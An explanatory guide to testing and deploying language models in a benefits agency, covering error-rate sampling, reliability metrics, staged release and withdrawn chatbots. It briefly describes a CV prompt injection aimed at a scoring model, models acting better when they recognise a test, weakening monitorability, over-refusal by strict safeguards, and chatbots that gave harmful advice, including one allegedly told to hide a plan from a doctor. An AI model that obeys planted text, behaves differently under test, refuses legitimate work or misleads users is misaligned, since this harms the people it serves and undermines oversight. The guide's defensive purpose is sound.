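| Logging | Conversations, with a sample for staff to read | Every request, refusal and change |
| Shutdown | Replace the assistant with the rules page | Suspend changes, restore old bank details and keep answering questions |

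The answering assistant needs little extra protection against hostile users because the agency has given it no access to private data and no power to act. It can still mislead an honest customer about an appeal deadline, so it needs a fixed table of deadlines whether or not anyone attacks it.

Checks before every change matter when the assistant can act. The joint guidance describes a customer-support agent whose permissions are set broadly at the start and not checked again. An intruder who compromises one add-on can then reach account management, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request afresh and putting a barrier between the support agent and the payment system would contain the damage.

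A useful standard for use (d) is the agency's ordinary web form. If the form requires a login, a code sent to the customer's phone and a seven-day wait, a change made through the assistant should go through the same checks, run by the same code. A thief who tricks the model is then no better off than one who opens the form. The assistant can still save customers time by explaining the form and filling it in.

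### The cost of turning honest people away

Strict filters also block honest users, and because these users far outnumber attackers, even a small error rate affects many of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of the agency's 50,000 conversations a year are hostile, and that a filter blocks 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It would block 95 hostile conversations and 998 honest ones. Some of the honest customers will give up after being blocked, while attackers can reword their messages and try again.

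AI companies face the same trade-off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, and users still get an answer from a less capable model. Even so, a 5% rate would affect 2,500 of 50,000 conversations. In cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The insurer's road-safety chatbot also refused legitimate requests.

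These figures are a good argument against relying on filters where limits on actions could provide the same protection. A seven-day wait inconveniences only people who are changing their bank details, while an overly sensitive filter can interrupt anyone. The figures are a weaker argument for removing filters altogether, because some harm, such as revealing another person's address, is done as soon as the reply appears.

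Deployers can also loosen safeguards for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two ways. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a legitimate need in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The agency could similarly filter anonymous visitors more strictly than logged-in customers.

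Identity checks also turn away some honest people. A woman who has just left a violent partner may urgently need her housing benefit paid into a new account, and may have lost access to the phone number on file. Her request is hard to distinguish from a thief's using a filter or fraud rule. The agency should keep the assistant's limits in place and give her a quick way to reach staff who can verify her identity by other means and make the change.

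## How can a deployer test whether a model is reliable enough for a class?

A deployer can run the model on a sample of its own cases, count the errors that matter, and work out whether the true error rate could still be above a limit it set in advance. Deciding what to count is hard. Finding enough cases is also hard, because serious errors are rare and a small sample may contain none.

### What to measure

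The same model can do one job well and another badly. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When GPT-4 judged plans instead of writing them, it labelled 61 of 100 correctly. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so as a safeguard it would have stopped only seven bad plans. An agency that uses a model to screen cases therefore needs to know both how often it rejects valid cases and how often it accepts invalid ones.

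GPT-4 alone produced 40 valid plans out of 100. When a separate program checked its plans and returned the faulty ones for revision, 88 ended up valid, but that result measures the model and the checker together. In use (c), recommending who is eligible, the benefits agency should save each recommendation before a caseworker sees it. Otherwise it won't know whether a low error rate comes from the model or from a caseworker who corrects its errors now but may have twice the caseload next year.

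An average can also hide rare but severe errors. The agency could separately count errors that might lead to someone losing their home, errors that a later payment would correct, and wording errors, and set a limit for each.

The deployer should also split the results by group, because the overall error rate doesn't show how errors differ between groups. In an invented example, a model makes 20 harmful errors in 1,000 test cases, a rate of 2%. Ten affect the 900 employees in the sample and ten affect the 100 self-employed applicants, so the rate is 1.1% for employees and 10% for the self-employed, about nine times as high.

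### How many clean cases are enough?

If the true rate of serious errors is p, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases contain no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no serious errors | Checking time at ten minutes each |
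|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

These numbers apply to each group separately. If the agency wants to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 for self-employed applicants, it needs to test the model on 300 of their files, however many files it has tested from applicants who are employees. Ten rewordings of one applicant's file don't count as ten cases, because a model that misreads one version will probably misread the others.

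A good model can fail a test of the minimum size. One that makes a serious error in 1 case in 1,000 still has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300 cases. The agency should therefore use a larger sample. With one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so 470 cases with one error are roughly as good as 300 with none. The agency must not adjust the prompt and rerun the test until it gets a clean result. A model with a true error rate of 1% passes a 300-case test about 5% of the time, but has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

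With limits invented for illustration, the agency's four uses would need very different amounts of testing.

| Use | What to count | Example limit | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Internal notes | Nothing, since the author rereads them | None | None |
| (b) Answering questions about the rules | Wrong answers that could cost a customer money | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| (c) Recommending who is eligible | Wrongful refusals and serious underpayments | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
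| (d) Open assistant that can change account details | Account changes without proof of identity | Zero | No number is enough |

At 10,000 applications a year, the limit for (c) would still allow ten households to receive a seriously wrong recommendation. For (d), testing cannot prove a rate of zero, and an attacker would look for inputs that the test left out. When even rare errors are unacceptable, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that blocks the error however often the model makes it, such as the identity check the agency already needs.

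### Turning one measurement into permissions

Counting a model's errors requires knowing the right answers. Several researchers have proposed other measurements, and some set rules for what a model may do at each score. The most explicit rules come from *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), which measured whether a model's judgement changes when a question is phrased in the negative. If a model supports an action when asked whether someone should take it, it ought to oppose the statement that they should not take it.

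They tested 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each dilemma came in four framings, and each model answered every framing 30 times, giving 26,880 responses. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. The models could only agree or disagree with each statement. The combined results for the eight US commercial models were as follows.

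| Statement | Answer counted as support for robbery | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | Agree | 40% |
| He should not rob the store | Disagree | 98% |
| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | Agree | 44% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | Disagree | 0% |

The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest shares:

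NSI = max(P) − min(P)

P is the share of responses that count as support for the action under a given framing. An index of 0 means the framing made no difference, and 1 means it completely reversed the answer. For the robbery dilemma, the index is 0.98 − 0 = 0.98. Only the first two statements differ by just the word "not", and they account for a swing of 58 points. The longer statements also change the goal and add a condition.

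Across all 14 dilemmas, the index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two small open-weight models, Phi-4-mini and LLaMA-3.2-1B. Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without. All of these models have newer successors, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

Elkins and Chun then divided the scale into three bands, with stricter limits in some fields.

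| Band | Medicine, education, science | Law | Finance, business, military | What the band permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.20 | Below 0.15 | Below 0.10 | Autonomous use, with ordinary logging |
| B | 0.20–0.49 | 0.15–0.39 | 0.10–0.34 | Human review of judgements in high-risk fields |
| C | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more | 0.35 or more | Human confirmation of every judgement |

### Are the bands safe to use?

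Elkins and Chun warn that they have not validated these thresholds. The values 0.20 and 0.50 are where gaps appeared among the 16 models they tested. Before a regulator could use the thresholds, someone would have to weigh the harm of each kind of error and check the thresholds on new data. Elkins and Chun offer the bands as triggers for a company's internal audit.

The data don't support autonomous use for any of the models. Elkins and Chun advise assigning bands by confidence interval rather than by the single measured value. The two steadiest models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both have 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.36, which reach well into band B. Some of the measured index is noise, because 30 random answers to each framing will differ a little even if framing has no effect. Correcting for this lowers Gemini 3 Flash's index from 0.18 to 0.07, so it would pass the finance limit instead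 of failing it.

The stricter limits for finance are hard to justify. Elkins and Chun set them because the average index was 0.65 on the financial dilemmas and 0.36 on the medical ones, a difference they call exploratory because each field had only two dilemmas. But a model that is less steady on financial questions will already get a higher index when a deployer tests it on them, so lowering the limit as well counts the same weakness twice. Possible harm would be a better reason for a stricter limit, and by that standard medicine should not have the most lenient one.

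Responses are also hard to score, because disagreement with "he should not rob the store" may be a judgment that robbery is permissible or a way of avoiding the question. Two trained people therefore read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that the index counted as support for the action, 39 were not real support, and in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action. Overall, 13% of the responses gave reasons that contradicted the model's decision. A caseworker who read only those reasons would misunderstand the recommendation.

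A model judge could not replace the human readers. GPT-4o-mini matched their labels 81% of the time, but it never used the labels for uncertainty or refusal. Its average F1 across the five labels was 0.35, below the 0.70 that the researchers set as a pass mark. GPT-5-mini, a newer judge, did worse and classified every answer as support or opposition. A deployer that wants to use the index should budget for people to read a sample of the answers.

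The index measures how steady a model's answers are, not whether they are right. A model that recommended refusing every applicant, however the question was worded, would score a perfect 0. A high score is more informative, because a model that gives the same answer to "she should receive the benefit" and "she should not receive the benefit" must be wrong about one of them. The agency could ask the model both versions of the question in every live case and send the case to a caseworker if the answers contradict each other. Elkins and Chun suggest something similar for band B, but nobody has yet tested whether it reduces errors.

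### Advice with no known right answer

Some recommendations can't be checked against a known correct answer, such as whether the agency's staff should telephone or write to applicants whose payslips are missing. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for such choices between two options, which records how far the situation can change before the model's recommendation changes.

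| Tier | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ask the same question ten times | Telephone or write? |
| 1 | Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse |
| 2 | Narrow the situation | Applicants who are deaf |
| 3 | Broaden it or move to a related one | Landlords whose documents are missing |

If the recommendation changes in tier 0 or 1, the advice has no warrant, because it isn't steady even for the original question. The warrant is conditional if the first change comes in tier 2, basic if it comes in tier 3, and strong if the recommendation never changes. In the missing payslips example, switching from telephoning to writing when the applicants are deaf is sensible. The certificate would be conditional, and the agency would learn from it that the advice needs an exception.

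Vardi and Sedoc checked the method on 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance by how widely the right advice should hold. For all six models tested, the average category the method assigned rose or stayed level as the experts' category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. On 100 other questions, people who answered independently agreed more when the certificate was stronger. The certificate also helped predict their agreement beyond what the model's stated confidence predicted.

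The main weakness is the small number of tests. In the main version, another model wrote eight questions for each of tiers 2 and 3, and an average of about four for tier 1. Even if the eight were a random sample of all the relevant situations, eight clean results would be compatible with the recommendation changing in up to 31% of them. A single change fails a tier, so the category also depends on how many tests are run. Advice that changes in 5% of narrower situations has a 66% chance of passing eight tests and almost no chance of passing 300. The exceptions the certificate finds are more useful than a rating of "strong". As with the negation index, a model may also be consistent but wrong.

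### A score for finished work

A summary or a table of figures can be wrong in several ways at once. The investment banker Prerit Ahuja designed a score for such documents in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026). A judge marks each document from 0 to 5 on seven qualities: factual accuracy, traceable evidence, consistent numbers, completeness, avoidance of unsupported claims, usefulness for a decision, and ease of checking. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends an average of at least 4.0 with no quality below 3.

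When four models wrote profiles of public companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.05 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 4.00. Both met the overall limit but would fail the second condition because they scored 2.67 for usefulness. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.48 with no score below 4, so it would pass.

However, the result depends on the marker, and every marker was a language model. The figures for the company profiles use marks from Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test. GPT-5.5 marked the same work about 0.7 points lower on average, enough to turn many passes into failures. Ahuja says scores should be compared only when they come from the same judge, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark of 4.0. A deployer would have to calibrate its judge against experienced staff for the scores to be meaningful.

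The tests also cut every document to 6,000 tokens, so they could not show whether a model would miss a clause on page 90 of a prospectus. The benefits agency could usefully check its case summaries against the same list of qualities. An average score across those qualities is less suitable for decisions, because good grammar and neat references don't make up for the wrong amount of rent.

### Certification for regulators

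In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not set an acceptable failure rate. They propose borrowing from aviation, where a critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system must handle. The developer would then have to show that the true failure rate stays below that limit. Neither step requires access to the model's internals.

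The measurement method makes many small random changes to an input and records how close the system comes to a wrong answer each time. It uses these distances to estimate how often the system would fail, including failures too rare to appear in the sample. This works only if the distances follow a normal distribution or can be mathematically transformed into one. They often don't when the system is a language model and the changes are random typing errors. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure, but the formal guarantee no longer held.

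Levy and Perl's bound for a whole category of inputs also requires a very large sample. Even with a measured failure rate of zero, it would take about 1.5 million sampled inputs to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the 3/n rule. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take more than a quintillion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative. Their worked example, a car's emergency braking system, illustrates the procedure but includes no measurements.

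The separation of roles is the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on the proposal's statistics. A project manager who has already paid for a system has a strong incentive to find its error rate acceptable. The agency could have someone outside the project publish the limit before the test starts, perhaps one serious error in 1,000 recommendations. The project team would then measure the system against that limit.

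| Method | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Error count on the deployer's own cases | How often the model is wrong, and for whom | Errors too rare for the sample; questions with no known answer |
| Negation Sensitivity Index | Whether rewording reverses a judgement | Whether the judgement is right |
| Reliance certificate | How widely a piece of advice holds | Whether the advice is right; situations nobody tried |
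| Capital-markets score | The quality of a finished document | Human markers; long documents |
| Statistical certification | Failure rate under small random changes to the input | Inputs outside the agreed range; guarantees for much language-model use |

None of these methods measures resistance to attack, which needs separate tests. For a high-risk use, the deployer should decide whether to go ahead with the model based on the error count, because it is the only method that directly counts wrong outcomes for applicants. The negation index and the certificate take little work, so the deployer can use them to reject an unsteady model before anyone spends 500 hours checking cases.

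### Why a good result may not carry over

The agency should test the model on each file as it stood when it arrived. By the time the agency closes a claim, a caseworker has obtained the missing payslip and corrected the misspelt address, so a test on the closed file doesn't show how the model handles such problems. The agency should also keep the applicants' own wording, because small changes in phrasing can change a model's response. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes of phrasing made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

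Because suppliers can change a model without notice, the agency should stay on one version if the contract allows. It can also rerun the same 300 cases every week and have ordinary code compare the answers with the previous week's. This takes little work, since no one has to check anything unless the answers change. If they do, the agency needs fresh cases to learn whether the new error rate is acceptable.

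A model may also recognise when a test is checking whether it will break a rule, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence. A model is more likely to recognise a staged temptation as a test than a check of whether it can read payslips, so the concern is greatest for agents with access to money or records. The agency can reduce this problem by testing on real files in the real system, so that the test looks the same as ordinary work.

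Monitoring a model in use is not enough on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. According to its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), those tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, reports that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

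### Staged release and Utah's prescription pilot

A deployer can also gather evidence after launch by starting with full human review and reducing it as results come in. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

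The pilot has three phases. According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients the review comes afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety" in Phase 1 before Phase 2 can begin. The department was replying to the Utah Medical Board (2026), which had complained that the state did not consult it. The board also argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another medicine.

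By the 3/n rule, 250 patients without a serious error would rule out a serious-error rate above about 1.2%. That may be adequate for harmless mistakes, but it is weak evidence about dangerous ones. It is also weak evidence about any one drug, since 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is only about 1.3 patients per drug. Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter condition, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would be much better evidence, because a system that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still miss a warning sign with antidepressants.

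Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At the launch, Deseret News (2026) had reported the company's figure of a 99% match with physicians' treatment plans, which may measure something different. These rates don't establish how safe the system is, because physicians may reject a sound recommendation out of caution and often accept a model's wrong advice. The physicians in the pilot also worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review.

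About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses, using a published risk scale, rated the disagreements so far as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk. The pilot was still in Phase 1 when the five-month results came out in May. Given those numbers, keeping physicians in place was the right decision. If a physician would not have signed one in eleven recommended renewals, review after the fact would mean calling patients who already have the tablets.

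The benefits agency could use a similar plan only for approving claims in full, because refusals and reductions need a caseworker anyway. Before it starts, it should replace "consistent safety" with a numerical limit. If the limit is one serious error in 1,000 approvals, the stages might be as follows.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | The model makes recommendations that caseworkers don't see | 300 approvals with no serious error |
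| Review before payment | A caseworker checks every approval | 3,000 approvals with no serious error |
| Review after payment | The agency pays, and a caseworker checks within a week | A further 3,000 with no serious error |
| Random checks | A caseworker checks 5% of approvals | None, as this is the last stage |

In the trial run, caseworkers decide without the model's influence, so their decisions make a fairer comparison than those of physicians reviewing a recommendation. When a caseworker and the model disagree, a senior colleague who doesn't know which decision came from the model should settle the case.

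The random checks have to continue for as long as the system runs. Samani and Atkeson note that a system that stops checking a model once it has proved reliable won't detect a later decline. But a small sample can't keep confirming the low error rate shown in the earlier stages. If the agency approves 10,000 claims a year automatically, a 5% sample contains 500, and a year without a serious error in the sample rules out only a rate above 0.6%. Showing again that the rate is below 0.1% would take six years, by which time the supplier will have replaced the model several times. The sample can still detect a sharp decline. If the serious error rate rose to 2%, the checks would have an 82% chance of finding at least one such error within two months. When they find one, the agency should return to reviewing every approval before payment. It should do the same whenever the supplier replaces the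 model.

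## When should a language model not be used at all?

A deployer should not use a language model if the law forbids the use, if ordinary software would give the exact answer, or if nothing outside the model would stop a serious error in time. If one of these conditions applies, the deployer can often solve the problem by changing the design, for example by removing the model's ability to act, instead of giving up the model.

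### Seven conditions that rule out a use

Some uses are forbidden no matter how accurate the model is. For example, the benefits agency is not allowed to cut residents' payments because of their social media posts, and its supplier's terms may ban other uses. Official guidance can go further than the law. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* tells public bodies not to use AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

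A model is also the wrong tool when a simple program would give the exact answer. New York City's MyCity website takes applications for childcare assistance. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that 46% of 140,760 applications were ineligible, and that the online form lacked basic checks on the child's age and the household's income. The city's technology office objected that the eligibility limits have exceptions, such as for homeless families. The auditors replied that a check can warn applicants without rejecting them. Ordinary code could give that warning by comparing the age and income entered with the limits, and a language model would only add a chance of error.

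Sometimes nobody can tell a right output from a wrong one in time. Tessa was a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to people at risk of eating disorders. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, that she could lose one or two pounds a week and should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day. Maxwell said this might sound harmless to most people. A specialist would have recognised the danger, but no specialist reads a live chat reply before the user does.

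A language model should not be used where its output goes straight to a person who may act on it and the result could be severe, irreversible harm. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman who had used ChatGPT to plan how to come off her epilepsy medication. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures, according to *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026). OpenAI said that newer versions are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention. These are allegations, but a company building a service for patients doesn't need to wait for a verdict before it excludes advice on changing doses.

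Human review can't justify a use if the reviewer lacks the time or authority to reject an output. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The UK Government's *Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* warns that when employees don't have time to check AI output, the problem may go unnoticed until it becomes a crisis.

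A language model should also not be used where hostile users can trigger powerful actions through it. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. The trick gains the applicant little if a recruiter reads the CV before inviting anyone, but it can secure an interview if the system sends invitations automatically based on the score.

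A deployer shouldn't rely on a model that nobody has properly measured on the real task. New York's technology office said its chatbot for business owners was more than 95% accurate. The Comptroller recalculated the rate from the number of questions people had asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office reported no inconsistent answers that month, but the Comptroller's auditors got different answers when they asked the same question twice.

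### When does review pay for itself?

In purely financial terms, reviewing a model's output is worthwhile only if:

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of reviewing a case

If a model errs in 4% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, and each error costs $500, review is worth at most 0.04 × 0.6 × $500 = $12 a case. If a review takes ten minutes, the deployer breaks even when the reviewer's time costs $72 an hour.

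Even that is optimistic, because reviewers sometimes overrule correct outputs. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct ones, and each such mistake also costs $500, review is worth $4.80 to $7.20 less per case. A second reviewer is worth even less. One who catches 40% of the errors the first reviewer missed saves $3.20 a case, which pays for less than three minutes of work.

When review costs more than it saves, the deployer can drop either the review or the model, but comparing the review's cost with its savings doesn't show which to drop. With a $10 review and another $8 for the errors that the first reviewer misses, the model costs $18 a case, plus the supplier's bill. It is worth buying only if the existing process, including its own errors, costs more than that total.

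Comparing the cost of review with the expected loss from errors can't settle whether to use a model where people's rights are affected, partly because the answer depends on whose loss counts. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a benefits agency $500 in appeal work but costs the family $20,000 when they lose their home. Using the agency's figure, a 15-minute review at $18 costs more than it saves. Using the family's figure, review is worth up to $480 a case, or more than six hours of a caseworker's time.

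Even with a better figure, the sum would let the agency's savings cancel out applicants' losses, but a family wrongly refused a benefit is owed a correct decision however much the agency saved on other cases. The sum would also justify the least review for people with the smallest claims, who may be the poorest. For these uses, the agency should treat review as a fixed requirement and use the sum only to decide whether to pay for more review.

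### Systems that organisations withdrew or restricted

New York City opened a chatbot in 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and the news site THE CITY found that its answers could lead businesses to break the law (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). The chatbot had indicated that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot running and added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice. The warning contradicted the chatbot's purpose, since people used it to find out what the law required.

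In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would close the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and presented the closure as a way to save money. It was offline by 4 February, nearly two years after journalists published its errors, so publicity alone is a poor way to get a faulty system withdrawn.

NEDA acted much faster, disabling Tessa on 30 May 2023, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. The researchers who built Tessa had tested a version that could give only prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated new ones. Cass said its contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. The researchers' tests no longer applied to the system people were using.

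West Midlands Police in England restricted Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant for office work. In October 2025, the force gave a safety advisory group a report on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters that mentioned a match against West Ham which never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, says that an interviewee traced the error to Copilot. The letter lists seven other inaccuracies but doesn't attribute them to AI. The group had already advised barring away fans, but planned to use the report to reconsider that advice. Cooke found that the force had not properly validated all the material.

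The acting chief constable then paused the force's use of Copilot, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*. A pause made sense while the force had no reliable way to check such material. But anyone with a list of past fixtures could have caught this error, so the lasting remedy is to check sources, whether or not the force resumes using Copilot.

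Other chatbots went offline soon after launch. Lucie, which had French government backing, was withdrawn within days in January 2025 after giving nonsensical answers. Yadav (2025) reports in *AI Chatbot Backed by French Government Bids World "Au Revoir"* that Linagora, one of Lucie's developers, admitted releasing it too soon. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau reports that the country's government chatbot, MyGOV AI, went offline in 2025 after users found similar faults, and was still suspended almost a year after its debut. A modest trial before launch would probably have caught faults that ordinary users found within days.

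### What does refusing a model cost?

Refusing to use a model can also hurt people. Around the time NEDA withdrew its chatbot Tessa, it was closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years and served tens of thousands of people a year. The head of another eating-disorder charity asked what would happen to those people. The UK government says its helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, according to *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) by LITRG, a group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes. A caller who can't get through may be better off using a model that is right nine times in ten, if she can check its answers.

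People may also make worse decisions without a model. In a hypothetical example, caseworkers alone wrongly refuse 6% of applicants, and caseworkers with a model wrongly refuse 4%. Over 10,000 applications, rejecting the model would leave 200 more households without money they were owed. An agency will miss this gain if it compares the model with a perfect caseworker instead of its actual caseworkers. Such a gain is realistic, since the clinicians in Nairobi made fewer errors when a model checked their work.

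A language model should be compared with the best alternative the organisation could provide. NEDA says its decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, but it chose to close the helpline, so it can't fairly count the lack of one in the chatbot's favour. It also had a safer option than the generative chatbot in the tested version, which used prewritten replies. An agency without a model can often still offer something, such as a page of rules or a call back from staff.

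As models improve, some uses that were once unwise become reasonable. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90% because of the team's work and better underlying models. GDS ran two public pilots with more than 10,000 users, then opened the chatbot to users of its app in March 2026 and announced it in May. The Government of Canada (2025) reports that experts evaluated the answers to 994 questions in a government trial and found 95% accuracy.

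The 90% for GOV.UK Chat falls within the range that auditors calculated for New York's chatbot, so a higher score can't explain why one launched while the other closed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and it says that many of the failures were incomplete answers. The designs also differ. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says that the chatbot doesn't attempt to give advice and tells users when to check the original guidance. During the pilots, its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts to make it misbehave. The true success rate of such attempts could still be about 0.6%, but the chatbot only answers questions, so a successful attacker couldn't use it to move anyone's money.

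GOV.UK Chat still makes mistakes that could cost people money. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot's answer was no, although such a gift can be taxable. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that she would not have to repay her winter heating payment. That depends on whether her total income exceeds £35,000, a figure that a simple calculator would require her to enter. The ODI, a British research institute, found that models generally answered citizens' questions accurately but got some badly wrong. The government can keep the chatbot for general guidance and send these two questions elsewhere.

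Better models can reduce errors and resist more attacks, but they can't make a banned use legal, give a caseworker more time, or improve on a calculation that is already exact.

### Do better models become harder to supervise?

In fields where a single error can do great damage, some researchers argue that more capable models make human supervision harder. Naito starts from a limit on reviewers' time:

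V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each review takes, and C is the total time reviewers have. A better model makes fewer errors per output, but it also makes outputs easier to produce, so V may grow faster than C. Reviewers miss V × p × (1 − d) errors, where p is the error rate and d is the fraction of errors they catch.

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 AI-assisted submissions, of which 4% contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 60% of those errors and miss the other 160. A better model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but the office now receives 50,000 submissions. The same reviewers have a fifth of the time for each and catch only 20% of the errors, so they miss 400.

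There are signs of such growth. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Hiring gives limited relief, since doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30% a year. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review.

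The argument is theoretical, and Naito describes the limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument applies only where anyone can submit material and no mechanical check can establish whether that material is correct. It doesn't apply to a hospital whose own staff use a diagnostic model, because the hospital can control the volume of material. The argument also depends on Naito's assumption that AI can't speed up checking as much as drafting, because each AI check would itself need checking.

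*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) raises a different objection, using policing as its example. An officer using a narrow tool can judge whether its output makes sense in context. A general-purpose model does the officer's analysis itself, so a proper check takes the time that the model was supposed to save. This objection is sound where checking an answer means working it out again, but the paper goes too far in calling human review of such work incoherent. An officer can confirm that a football match took place without rewriting the report. Agents take more work to check because they can reach a right result for the wrong reasons, so reviewers have to examine the steps as well as the result (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

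Better models also weaken the financial case for review. If the error rate falls from 4% to 0.4%, reviewers who rarely see an error catch only 30%, and each error loses $500, then review saves 60 cents a case. A manager watching costs would stop paying for it. Yet 10,000 benefit decisions would still contain 40 errors, each of which could lead to someone losing their home. This is not a reason to choose a weaker model, but a deployer should set a limit on cases per reviewer before giving a better model more work.

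### A decision procedure

A deployer can ask these questions in order:

1. Do the law or the supplier's terms forbid the use? If yes, stop.
2. Would a table, formula or ordinary program give the exact answer? If yes, use it for that part, and continue only with the rest.
3. Could someone who tricks the model cause serious harm through it? If yes, stop until a control outside the model prevents that.
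4. Could an ordinary mistake seriously damage someone's health, finances, housing or rights? If no, go ahead, with a notice if the public uses the system, and let the break-even sum decide whether to add review.
5. Can an arbiter or a qualified reviewer recognise a wrong output before it takes effect? If no, stop.
6. Does any human reviewer have enough time for each case and the power to reject the output? If no, stop until they have both.
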